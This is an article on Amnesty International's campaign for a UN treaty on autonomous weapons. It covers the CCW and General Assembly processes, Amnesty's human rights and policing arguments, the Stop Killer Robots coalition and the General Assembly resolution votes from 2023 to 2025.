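# Amnesty International's campaign for a United Nations treaty on autonomous weapons

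## The two UN forums and Amnesty's place in them

Since 2014, Amnesty International has been asking governments at the United Nations to agree a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making the decision. In 2018, it asked for legally binding standards to keep humans at the core of a weapon's "critical functions", such as identifying, selecting and engaging targets, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty International backs campaign to ban killer robots*. When Latin American and Caribbean governments called for binding law in February 2023, Amnesty backed them in *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023). It also welcomed their decision to work outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the Geneva treaty under which talks had stalled.

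Governments disagree over whether the rules should be legally binding. A treaty, or a protocol added to an existing treaty, binds every state that ratifies it, while a political declaration or a set of guidelines creates no legal obligations. The UN Secretary-General and many states have come to favour an approach called "prohibitions and regulations", which would ban some autonomous weapons and set conditions on the use of the rest. The weapons proposed for the ban are those that nobody can properly control and those that target people, known as anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

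### What the treaty would cover

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. UN documents usually call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Campaigners call them "killer robots", which suggests something from a film. To counter that impression, the roboticist Noel Sharkey described them in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) as computer-directed weapons that identify and attack targets on their own after launch.

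The Russian KUB-BLA is a loitering munition, a small drone that searches for a target and then flies into it and explodes. *The story so far*, a timeline kept by the main campaigning coalition, Stop Killer Robots, notes reports of its use in Ukraine in 2022 and describes two ways of guiding it. An operator can direct it to a target by video link or, reportedly, an onboard guidance system can do so. If that system attacks because its sensor readings match a target profile, with nobody approving the strike, the munition is working as an autonomous weapon. Whether the same model counts as one therefore depends on how its user sets it up, which makes it hard to write a ban as a list of products.

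A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a pilot, possibly a continent away, watches the camera feed, picks the target and fires. Campaigners distinguished between the two from the start. *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (Wareham, 2013) recorded that the campaign would not widen its call to include a ban on armed drones. Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition, because a person still decides whether to attack. But the difference is fairly small if that person approves each suggestion after only a glance.

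Campaigners and many diplomats call the missing element "meaningful human control". Roughly, it means that a person understands and influences a use of force enough to judge whether it is lawful and to answer for it afterwards. The term has no agreed legal definition. In 2013, Thomas Nash of Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, observed in Amnesty International UK's *States take first step towards curbing the threat of killer robots* that the British government already agreed that weapons must stay under human control. The UN still had to settle what those words meant.

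Two bodies of law are relevant to that judgement. International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. It requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and it forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots argued in 2013 that machines lack the judgement to comply with either rule. Better machines would weaken that argument, which is partly a prediction about technology, but they would not resolve the campaign's other legal concern, that nobody could say whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer is responsible for an unlawful killing.

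International human rights law protects individuals against the state in peace as well as in war, and it governs police use of force. It restricts killing much more than the rules for the battlefield do. In general, police may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Amnesty cares about this standard more than most disarmament groups do, and that has been a complication in Geneva because the CCW covers armed conflict but not policing.

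### Geneva and New York

The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty. Its main text sets general rules, and five protocols restrict particular weapons. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state must accept at least two protocols to join. The treaty has 128 parties, known as High Contracting Parties.

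A CCW agreement on autonomous weapons would probably be a sixth protocol. Supporters often point to the blinding laser protocol of 1995, which outlawed a weapon before armies had used it. China cited the same precedent in 2016, when it first called for new law on autonomous weapons.

The parties began discussing the subject in informal expert meetings in 2014. Since 2017 they have continued in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to every party despite its name. The group discusses the subject and makes recommendations, but decisions are made by the annual meeting of the parties or by the Review Conference, which normally takes place every five years; the sixth was in December 2021 and the seventh in November 2026. All these bodies work by consensus in practice, so a proposal passes only if no party formally objects. One delegation can therefore stop the rest from opening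 negotiations, with little consequence for itself, since the usual result is another year of talks.

A year of meetings in 2018 produced only an agreement to keep talking. In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021), the coalition's coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, called consensus the convention's "fundamental weakness". But consensus also reassures the military powers that nobody will outvote them, and a treaty without those powers might bind mainly states that have no such weapons. Brian Wood, then head of Amnesty's arms control work, was worried about this in April 2013. Wareham recorded that Wood named the United States, Israel, Russia, China and South Korea as the countries doing the research. Wood saw the problem as how to get them into the room and convince them that a ban was the safest way to protect themselves.

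In the General Assembly in New York, by contrast, each of the 193 UN member states has one vote, and a majority can pass a resolution over any state's objection. Disarmament resolutions go first to the First Committee, where every member state also has a seat, and then to the full Assembly for a second vote, so two different tallies often circulate for the same resolution. These resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly can use them to ask the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, to set up a working group, or to convene a conference to write a treaty. Any resulting treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so a government that is outvoted can avoid the treaty's limits on weapons by not joining.

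### The Arms Trade Treaty

Amnesty had already seen states fail to agree on one treaty by consensus and then adopt it by vote. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 prohibits states from transferring conventional weapons that they know would be used to commit genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2013), the General Assembly asked governments in 2006 for their views on such a treaty, and more than 100 replied. A group of experts examined its feasibility in 2008, and a working group open to all member states met twice in 2009. At the end of that year the Assembly decided to hold a negotiating conference in 2012. The conference met for four weeks in July 2012 and ended without agreement on a text, so states held a final conference from 18 to 28 March 2013.

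The final conference also needed consensus, and on its last day Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. *Efforts to Replace Piecemeal System of Global Arms Restraint with Binding Treaty*, the UN's account on ReliefWeb, describes hours of argument, much of it about what "consensus" means. Mexico suggested adopting the treaty anyway, arguing that the UN had no real definition of the word. Syria read out a legal opinion that consensus means the absence of formal objections. Russia sided with Syria on the procedure and spoke of an "unacceptable manipulation". Kenya, speaking for itself and eleven other states, then proposed sending the text to the General Assembly.

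Waltz and Smith, writing for Amnesty International USA the next day, expected that the treaty would almost certainly pass there. It passed on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The three states that had blocked the text five days earlier voted against it. Angola and Cape Verde told the UN afterwards that they had meant to vote in favour.

It is harder to say how much of this was Amnesty's doing. Its *UN puts human rights at heart of historic Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) describes the organisation as "instrumental" in civil society efforts going back to the early 1990s. UNODA also traces the process to civil society groups and Nobel peace laureates in the 1990s, but does not name Amnesty. These accounts are decent evidence that campaigners got the subject onto the agenda, but they do little to establish any one organisation's share.

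Wood applied the lesson to autonomous weapons within three weeks. On 22 April 2013, before the CCW had taken up the subject, Wood told fellow campaigners that they could take a ban to a special conference called by the General Assembly. Wood thought a process outside the UN might be very difficult given who was making the weapons, though sympathetic governments had used one to write their own treaty on anti-personnel mines after the CCW failed to agree a total ban in the 1990s.

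The precedent applies only loosely, however. In March 2013 there was a finished text, and only three governments blocked it. The Assembly had also created the conference itself, and Wood pointed out in Amnesty International's *UN* (2013), a press release on the blocked text, that the founding resolution allowed for the Assembly to step in if consensus failed. The Assembly has no such link to the CCW, which has its own parties and procedures. It cannot bypass those parties to adopt a CCW protocol, so it would have to start a separate negotiation. The politics also differ. The United States and Australia were among the states Kenya spoke for in 2013, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots lists both among the governments that repeatedly dismissed calls for negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2018.

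### What Amnesty can do without a vote

Only states can vote or table a draft for decision in either forum. Amnesty attends as an observer, alone or with other non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Observers can speak when the chair allows it, as the Stop Killer Robots coalition (2025) did in the First Committee on 17 October 2025. They also publish briefings for delegates and hold side events, which are panel discussions around the official sessions. In May 2025, 96 states attended the Assembly's first meeting devoted to autonomous weapons. The coalition held a side event on human rights alongside it, with speakers from Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

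In 2021, Amnesty and the coalition also presented a petition for new law to the president of the CCW's Review Conference. According to Digital Watch's *Stop Killer Robots*, the signatories came from more than 102 countries.

Much of the persuading has to happen in capitals, because governments write their diplomats' positions there. Amnesty's national sections give it an advantage here, and Wood promised in 2013 to use them. The work described in a campaign guide by Amnesty International UK (2020) includes finding politicians willing to press the government and propose a national ban, getting the press interested, and having student groups ask their universities to promise publicly not to contribute to killer robots. Such work sometimes seems to succeed. The coalition credits its campaigners in Brussels with a 2018 Belgian parliamentary resolution that backed a prohibition, though this is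 its own account of its influence.

Campaigners depend on states for access to CCW meetings, even as observers. In 2015 the United Kingdom objected to their attending an informal CCW consultation, which by the coalition's account broke a 20-year practice. Russia has since made similar objections.

### Stop Killer Robots

Amnesty does much of this work through Stop Killer Robots, a coalition known until recently as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Seven NGOs set it up at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012 and launched it publicly in London on 23 April 2013. At first it demanded a complete ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. It now seeks a treaty "to prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons, according to its *About Us* page. Membership grew from 68 organisations in January 2017 to 100 at the end of 2018, and now exceeds 300. Human Rights Watch coordinated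 the coalition until 2021.

Amnesty joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots before its public launch. The participants' list for a planning conference on 22 April 2013, held in Amnesty International UK's building, identifies it as a member, and at the conference Wood thanked those who had pressed Amnesty to join. Amnesty was not among the nine organisations named in the launch statement as members of the Steering Committee, the coalition's main decision-making body. It had a seat by October 2018, when the campaign's *Steering Committee members* (2018) listed eleven organisations, and it still has one. Within Amnesty, the arms control team at the International Secretariat, Amnesty Tech (its technology programme) and the national sections do the work.

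Amnesty International calls itself a "founding member", which is fair if it means joining before the launch. A joint campaign page by Stop Killer Robots goes further and calls Amnesty a "co-founder". The 2013 launch statement contradicts this by saying that the seven founders all came from the nine organisations on the first Steering Committee.

A seat on that committee gives Amnesty a say in what the coalition does, but it does not make every coalition statement Amnesty's. Amnesty's position is what it says in its own name. When the 2021 Review Conference ended without agreement, for example, Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* carried the coalition's condemnation, on an Amnesty website, under a quotation from Richard Moyes, who works for Article 36.

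## 2014 to 2021: Amnesty's human rights case in Geneva

Amnesty first put its own position to the CCW on 13 May 2014, the opening day of the parties' first expert meeting on autonomous weapons. Amnesty International (2014) asked for a prohibition that would apply to policing as well as war, and that would include "less-lethal" weapons, such as those that fire tear gas, rubber bullets or electric-shock darts, because these can kill too. Governments not ready for this could support a moratorium instead. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had proposed one in 2013, under which states would stop testing, producing and using such weapons until they had agreed an international framework. Amnesty also asked the parties to replace their informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, "with a view to future negotiations".

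A few weeks later Amnesty made the same case in a written statement to the UN Human Rights Council. Amnesty International (2014) added that any state wanting such weapons should first show "beyond reasonable doubt" that each specific use would be lawful. This is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction, and it would be very hard to meet for a weapon that does not exist yet. The following year Amnesty kept the burden of proof on states but dropped the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt".

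### The 2015 briefing

Amnesty set out its full argument in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a briefing it launched at the second expert meeting in April 2015. The briefing mostly leaves the discussion of battlefield use to Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross, and makes five arguments about policing.

Amnesty's case starts with Article 1.2 of the CCW, which since a 2001 amendment has excluded "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". A CCW rule on autonomous weapons might therefore bind a country's army at war but leave its riot police free to use them. Amnesty concluded that the CCW talks should not hold up work elsewhere, and it proposed a working group on human rights within the CCW.

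The legal obstacle is smaller than this suggests. The briefing quotes paragraph 2 of the amended article but does not discuss paragraph 7, which deals with future protocols. Mexico addressed paragraph 7 in a declaration when it ratified the amendment in 2003. The declaration appears in Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article I of the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database. Mexico understood the paragraph to mean that future protocols could still apply to riots and similar disturbances. On that reading, the parties could include police robots in a sixth protocol. But the parties decide by consensus, so any government that wanted to keep its police out of the treaty could refuse, and Amnesty's worry was still a reasonable political forecast.

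Few governments in Geneva were considering police use of autonomous weapons, and by Amnesty's account the general view was that these were purely military weapons. Amnesty replied that states often use military weapons outside armed conflict, that soldiers often do police work, and that human rights law continues to apply in war. It named six states that had acknowledged the importance of human rights law at CCW meetings in November 2013 and May 2014: Croatia, Egypt, the Holy See, Mexico, Sierra Leone and South Africa. Others said that the CCW talks should not stop the Human Rights Council from acting. Ireland moved closer to Amnesty's position in April 2015, when it told the second expert meeting that the matter went beyond humanitarian law and that human rights forums needed to address it, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015).

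To show that police robots were a realistic prospect, Amnesty listed products already on sale or in development. A Spanish company advertised its RiotBot as the first robot designed specifically for riot control, and pictured it with launchers for pepper projectiles. The ShadowHawk, an American drone, could carry a shotgun or a grenade launcher, and a sheriff's office in Texas had acquired one for surveillance. Much of this information came from company websites and arms-fair brochures, which are better evidence of what firms hoped to sell than of how police forces used it. Amnesty acknowledged that people still made the targeting and firing decisions. The ShadowHawk's "fully autonomous function" applied to its avionics, not to decisions about whom to shoot.

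The briefing's main argument is that autonomous weapons could not meet the standards for police use of force. The 1979 Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials and the 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, both UN documents, set out these standards. Neither is a treaty, though Amnesty maintains that their central provisions reflect binding law. Police must try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and may use force only when strictly necessary. Principle 9 of the Basic Principles adds much stricter conditions for firearms.

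### Principle 9 and a police robot

Suppose a police force sends an unsupervised armed robot into a block of flats after a report of a stabbing. The robot finds a man with a knife in a corridor and a woman lying on the floor two metres behind him.

The robot must first establish that someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Its cameras can probably recognise a knife and measure the distance to the woman. But the threat also depends on what the man intends, and he may be about to drop the knife. A police officer in the corridor might fire in self-defence, but the robot has no life to defend, so only a threat to somebody else could justify firing.

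It must also identify who poses that threat. The man may be the attacker, or a neighbour who took the knife from the attacker and is now guarding the victim. An officer would probably shout a question and judge the answer, partly by tone of voice.

Even if he is the attacker, force must be necessary, and shooting him protects nobody if he is about to collapse from his own injuries. Less extreme means must also be insufficient, and an officer has several, such as talking, stepping back, waiting for a negotiator or using a shock device. Amnesty argues that a lawful robot would have to carry such alternatives, use them competently and recognise when they had failed. The robot does have the advantage that it can wait at no risk to itself when a frightened officer might fire.

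Principle 9 sets an even higher threshold for shooting to kill, allowing it only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The robot may shoot to kill if the man raises the knife over the woman and nothing else can stop him in time, but not merely to prevent his escape if he runs for the stairs. The results of all these tests can change within a second, so the robot would have to keep repeating them until the encounter was over.

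### What better machines would change

In 2015 Amnesty thought it impossible to program a robot to do police work lawfully. It argued that persuasion and de-escalation need empathy, and that every situation is different. In support, it cited an open letter from October 2013 in which computing experts from 37 countries said there was no clear scientific evidence that robots had the necessary abilities or would soon acquire them. Amnesty's prediction looks less certain now that chatbots can hold long conversations with people. If a machine ever met the legal requirements more reliably than police officers do, this part of Amnesty's case would fail.

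Amnesty allowed for that possibility. Even if engineers solved every technical problem, it wrote, questions of ethics and legal accountability would remain.

A court cannot punish a machine, and according to Amnesty none of the people who might be held responsible for it could reasonably foresee how it would react in the countless situations it might face. A superior could neither prevent its unlawful acts nor reprimand it afterwards, and the victim's family would lose their right to a remedy. Israel disagreed at the April 2015 meeting, saying that the people who develop and use such a weapon are responsible for ensuring that it operates lawfully. A government could partly close the gap in accountability by making police forces compensate families for any harm their robots cause, regardless of fault, but that would not identify anyone who deserved to go to prison.

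If better machines were also more predictable, commanders could foresee what they would do, which would help with accountability. Amnesty later addressed this point in *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General. Amnesty argued that a robot following a fixed program cannot keep reassessing the person it confronts, as policing standards require, while one that adapts to that person's every move would be "inherently unpredictable" and therefore outside meaningful human control. This argument does not depend on machines being crude, so it is more likely than the 2015 version to hold up as they improve. Its weak point is that human officers are unpredictable too, although a court can question and punish them.

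Amnesty's own evidence on accountability came from American drone strikes in Pakistan. It had documented killings in these strikes and found that nobody had carried out the investigations it called for. Amnesty blamed this partly on the distance between the operator and the victim, which autonomy would increase. But people had controlled every strike, which suggests that human control does not produce accountability when a government does not want it.

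The argument from dignity depends least on technology, because it applies even to a machine that makes no mistakes. Acheson (2016), in *Out from the shadows*, reported Heyns's view that targeting by an autonomous weapon reduces human beings to zeroes and ones in a computer. Not everyone found this decisive. Canada had asked in 2015 about the dignity of the people whose lives such weapons might save. Greece was uneasy about handing life-and-death decisions to machines, but asked what the legal basis for a ban would be if the weapons could fully comply with humanitarian law. It could think only of the Martens clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to the principles of humanity and the public conscience, and it doubted that this was enough.

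### Weapons reviews and precision

Several governments thought existing law could deal with the problem. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Wareham recorded that Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States pointed to such reviews in April 2015. The British delegation saw "no reason to believe" that humanitarian law could not cope with more automation.

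Amnesty replied that Article 36 does not explain how to conduct a review, that only a few countries were known to have a formal procedure, and that those countries often did not share the results. The reviews also apply only to weapons for war, and the law of war differs from the law of policing. For example, police may use tear gas in some circumstances, but armies may not use it in armed conflict. Amnesty still wanted reviews while there was no ban, but with an independent body testing the weapons for both military and police use.

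At the same meeting, China raised a further objection, asking why governments had gone on to create the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention if Article 36 was enough. The question is a good one, since a government can use a review only to check whether a weapon breaks the existing rules. Adding a new rule is a separate decision that governments have to make together.

The other main defence of autonomy was that it might spare civilians. Israel suggested in 2015 that careful use of such weapons "may even promote compliance" with humanitarian law. The United States told the April 2016 meeting that "human-machine teaming" had already improved soldiers' ability to tell targets from civilians and given them more time to check before firing. In a reply that Acheson quoted, Amnesty cited the "Drone Papers", documents about American drone strikes that the news site The Intercept had published.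 According to these documents, 90% of the people killed during one five-month period were not the intended targets.

The American claim concerned machines that help people choose targets, and the figure in the Drone Papers concerned strikes that people had ordered, so neither side's evidence was really about autonomous weapons. The figure does show that strikes using advanced technology can still be very imprecise, but an advocate of autonomy could also cite it as proof that humans choose targets badly.

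### The 2018 call for a ban

The formal expert group that Amnesty had asked for began in 2017 with a mandate to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", as Bruun noted in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*.

Fourteen states supported a prohibition in April 2016. By the expert group's meeting in April 2018 there were 26, including Austria, Brazil and Egypt, according to an Amnesty International press release that August. China wanted a protocol that prohibited only the use of fully autonomous weapons. Amnesty backed the coalition's call for a complete ban and again complained that governments were overlooking the police, this time citing Israel's use of semi-autonomous drones to drop tear gas on protesters in Gaza.

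Amnesty said that France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a binding prohibition and were all known to be developing autonomous weapons. France and the United Kingdom had told the 2015 meeting that they had no plans ever to acquire *fully* autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true, depending on how much autonomy counts as full. The scope of a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" would have depended on the same definition.

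### From a ban to prohibitions and regulations

The Stop Killer Robots coalition changed its demand in late 2019. On 18 October its speaker told the General Assembly's First Committee that the coalition was still working to "preemptively ban fully autonomous weapons" (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019)). In November it circulated a design for a treaty, *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019)), which Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School, had written with her students.

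Docherty's treaty would apply to every weapon that selects its target by processing sensor data, including some that armies already have. All states would have to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. They would have to give up weapons that by their nature cannot be used under such control, such as those too complex for the user to understand. They could keep the rest under rules that might require operators to understand the weapon before activating it, or limit how long it can run, how large an area it can cover and what it can attack.

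The stated reason for such a wide scope was to prevent dangerous technology from escaping regulation. The older demand had applied only to weapons without meaningful human control, so a government could avoid it by insisting that its own weapons had enough control. Docherty also chose the term "use of force" because it applies to policing as well as armed conflict. Amnesty had been asking for policing to be covered since 2014, but the paper does not mention Amnesty, so its influence on this choice is unclear.

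The paper suggested that the treaty "could" also ban weapons that select people as targets, even if they are under meaningful human control. Such weapons would represent a person by data such as weight, heat or sound, which Docherty considered an affront to dignity. The proposed ban later became a firm demand. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) compares it to the ban on anti-personnel landmines, and adds that most armed forces would have to change little because such systems are not widely used.

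Amnesty had adopted the new design by December 2021. Piasecka's article for Amnesty, *Towards a ban on killer robots*, called for both bans and for regulation of other autonomous weapons. In 2024, Amnesty specified that the bans would cover development, production, use and trade. The ban on targeting people would apply to any weapon that is triggered by a person's presence or uses human characteristics to recognise its targets. A defensive system that fires only at incoming missiles would fall under the regulations instead.

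The newer demand would have much the same effect on policing as a total ban. Police use weapons almost exclusively against people, so, as Amnesty pointed out, a ban on targeting people would rule out autonomous weapons in law enforcement altogether. Nobody would have to prove that a robot could never satisfy Principle 9. The demand is less strict on the battlefield, where a weapon that recognises tanks would be legal under the right conditions, even if it killed the people inside them.

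### The Sixth Review Conference

The parties had a chance to open negotiations at the Review Conference of December 2021. Amnesty spoke in its own name twice during the expert group's preparatory session, on 29 and 30 September, according to the speaker lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). On 2 November it launched its petition with the coalition, and a social media filter that showed users how they might appear to a weapon's sensors. Amnesty International (2021) counted 66 states then in favour of a binding framework, and named Russia, Israel and the United States among those that considered new law premature.

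The conference met from 13 to 17 December. By then the petition, which included a call to prohibit machines that target people, had more than 17,000 signatures, according to Piasecka. By the end of the week, 68 states were calling for a legal instrument. The CCW had 125 parties at the time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, so this was probably a little over half of them, but a majority was not enough because the CCW decides by consensus.

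The parties did not open negotiations, which Amnesty International UK blamed mainly on opposition from Russia and the United States. Instead, they gave the expert group another ten days of meetings in 2022 to consider proposals and work out "possible measures" by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons to continue work in 2022*. Verity Coyle, a senior adviser at Amnesty, said the CCW had again shown "its inability to make meaningful progress". She wanted committed states to start a process outside the CCW, as others had done for landmines and cluster munitions.

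## 2023 to 2025: the General Assembly resolutions

By the end of the 2021 Review Conference, several governments wanted more than another round of talks. Amnesty International UK noted that the Austrian foreign minister and New Zealand's disarmament minister had called for new international law, and the incoming coalitions in Norway and Germany had promised to act. These governments went to the General Assembly rather than negotiating only with willing states, as had been done for the landmine treaty. In the Assembly, a majority can pass a resolution, and states that never joined the CCW also have a seat.

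The Assembly also suited governments that want rules but dislike treaties negotiated outside the UN. Egypt had backed a prohibition on autonomous weapons by 2018, but the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023) records it saying on 1 November 2023 that it would abstain on resolutions about the landmine and cluster munition treaties, partly because states had concluded them "outside the framework of the United Nations". Cuba complained at the same session that states had adopted the Arms Trade Treaty through a "premature vote". Both countries voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons that December, but their complaints suggest that neither of the usual ways around a veto, negotiating outside the UN or adopting a treaty by vote, would please everyone who wants a treaty.

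The first step in New York was a joint statement on autonomous weapons, which 70 states delivered in the First Committee in 2022. Opponents cannot vote down a joint statement, but the supporters needed a resolution to give UN officials instructions.

In February 2023, Amnesty welcomed a declaration by Latin American and Caribbean states. In September, 15 Caribbean states endorsed their own declaration, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). On 5 October, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, who heads the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly appealed to governments to negotiate a treaty by 2026. Austria then put forward a General Assembly resolution each autumn from 2023 to 2025. All three passed easily, but none launched negotiations. The table gives the committee votes for all three years and the plenary votes for the first two.

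| Resolution | Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | First Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 78/241 | General Assembly, 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 79/62 | First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 79/62 | General Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 80/57 | First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

### Resolution 78/241

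The UN General Assembly's first resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), stressed the "urgent need" to address the problem, "in particular" through the CCW's expert group. It asked Guterres to collect governments' views and report on them within a year, and to invite views from the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. It also put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2024.

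Russia objected even to this, calling the expert group the "only and best forum". It argued that the group includes every important state doing research on these weapons and balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. Russia also said that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators and that existing law fully covers them. It opposed both a treaty and a moratorium.

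The point about participation is serious, but Russia did not want a treaty from the expert group either, and could block one there.

Russia announced that it would also vote against four paragraphs. One noted a 2022 Human Rights Council resolution on new military technology, and another acknowledged the regional conferences. The other two invited views from civil society and put the subject on the next year's agenda. Russia complained of an "undue focus" on human rights and ethics. Iran, which abstained, said it supported human rights in principle but thought them out of place in First Committee documents. It also objected to the lack of a definition of the weapons and to the text's praise for an event whose organisers had excluded some states.

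The United States voted in favour and welcomed the chance for civil society to send its views. But it told the committee that it did not support "a parallel process" and that the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument. It preferred draft articles meant to clarify how humanitarian law applies, which it had submitted to the expert group with six other states, including Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom.

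Voting for the resolution did not commit a country to supporting a treaty. Human Rights Watch counted more than 100 countries that considered a treaty necessary and urgent, far fewer than the 164 that voted for the resolution in committee.

In the UN General Assembly's roll-call vote on 22 December, Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against the resolution. China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

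In *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), Stop Killer Robots welcomed the resolution as a step forward but said it did not go far enough because it did not call for negotiations. Amnesty's backing for the resolution is recorded only through the coalition. Amnesty responded in its own name by sending Guterres its views.

### Amnesty's submission and the Secretary-General's report

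Amnesty's submission, dated 24 April 2024, was about policing. In it, Amnesty repeated the arguments about control and dignity that it had been making for a decade and added a newer one about data. Many police forces already keep large databases that link people's faces or other biometric data to their criminal records. Amnesty thought it would be "a short step" to feed these into an autonomous weapon that looks for suspects. Facial recognition can lead to profiling by ethnicity, race or gender, so such a weapon could reproduce unlawful discrimination.

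Amnesty also argued that autonomous weapons would damage policing even when they worked, because policing depends on trust between officers and the public. This argument is plausible but harder to prove than the legal points, and it would also apply to many remotely operated police machines.

The UN Secretary-General's report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), often goes by its document number, A/79/88. Human Rights Watch counted 58 submissions, some of them joint, from more than 73 countries, and 33 from the Red Cross and civil society groups. The UN printed Amnesty's submission in an annex, along with a joint one from six Paraguayan organisations, including Amnesty's Paraguayan section. The main summary draws only on governments' submissions, so it gives a rough idea of how widely governments shared Amnesty's concerns.

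States were paying somewhat more attention to human rights law. Several doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with it, and the summary includes the point that its rules on force are stricter than those of humanitarian law. States also raised algorithmic bias and its effects on marginalised groups. The summary has one sentence on policing, which reports several states' concern that "domestic law enforcement officials" might use the weapons. It appears in a paragraph that begins with terrorists and criminals obtaining them. Policing had received even less attention in Geneva in 2015, when most delegations treated the weapons as purely military, but one sentence is still very little in a summary of more than a dozen pages.

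Governments also disagreed about where to hold the discussion. Several warned that parallel processes could be counterproductive and fragment the discussion, while others valued the Assembly because every state belongs to it. One suggestion was that the Assembly itself could consider opening treaty negotiations.

### Resolution 79/62 and the two-day limit

In the UN General Assembly's second resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), states agreed to hold two days of "open informal consultations" in New York in 2025. By comparison, the CCW parties had already given their expert group up to 20 days of meetings across 2024 and 2025. The New York talks were meant to further understanding of the issues, and the Assembly gave them no text to negotiate. They had to proceed "in full complementarity" with the expert group. The Assembly also urged the group to finish its work on the elements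 of an instrument as soon as possible, preferably by the end of 2025.

The supporters had wanted a stronger resolution. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) blames "a small number of highly-militarised states", without naming them, for demanding changes that greatly reduced the resolution's scope. Human Rights Watch (2024) wrote that the resolution does not mandate negotiations because a few states, "notably the United States", vigorously opposed it.

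Austria had 161 votes in committee, so it could have kept a stronger text and still passed it with a smaller majority. The sponsors apparently preferred a weak resolution that the United States would support to a strong one that it would oppose. This may have been sensible, since a treaty depends more on the support of the military powers than a resolution does. But it also meant that the campaign still had to bargain in New York with the states that were blocking it in Geneva. The coalition instead concluded that the subject needed a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none", although the Assembly already fits that description.

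Yes votes in the UN General Assembly plenary rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, which Human Rights Watch took as a sign of "wide and growing state support". A comparison of the two roll calls is less encouraging. Seventeen of the states that voted yes in 2024, including Sierra Leone, a co-sponsor of the 2023 text, had not voted at all the year before, when the vote fell on the Friday before Christmas. Among the states that voted both times, four switched to yes (Madagascar, Mali, Niger and the United Arab Emirates) and seven switched from yes to abstaining (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania and Ukraine).

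Apart from Nicaragua, the states that dropped out are Ukraine and countries that border Russia or Ukraine. The war in Ukraine is the most likely explanation, because a government that fears a Russian attack has an obvious reason not to limit its own weapons. If so, supporters of a treaty will not win these states back with better legal arguments.

India switched from voting no to abstaining, while North Korea did the reverse and joined Belarus and Russia in voting no. China, Fiji, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Türkiye also abstained. The number of sponsors fell from 43 states, including Austria, to 27. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands had sponsored the first text but not the second.

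Amnesty's support for this resolution, too, is on record only through the coalition.

### The consultations of May 2025

The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Three days earlier, in *This is Real Life, Not Science Fiction*, an article for Amnesty's American section, Sabeh (2025) urged all states to raise human rights law and the use of autonomous weapons outside armed conflict. Sabeh thought the discussions could produce a draft text for treaty negotiations, though the Assembly had not asked for one.

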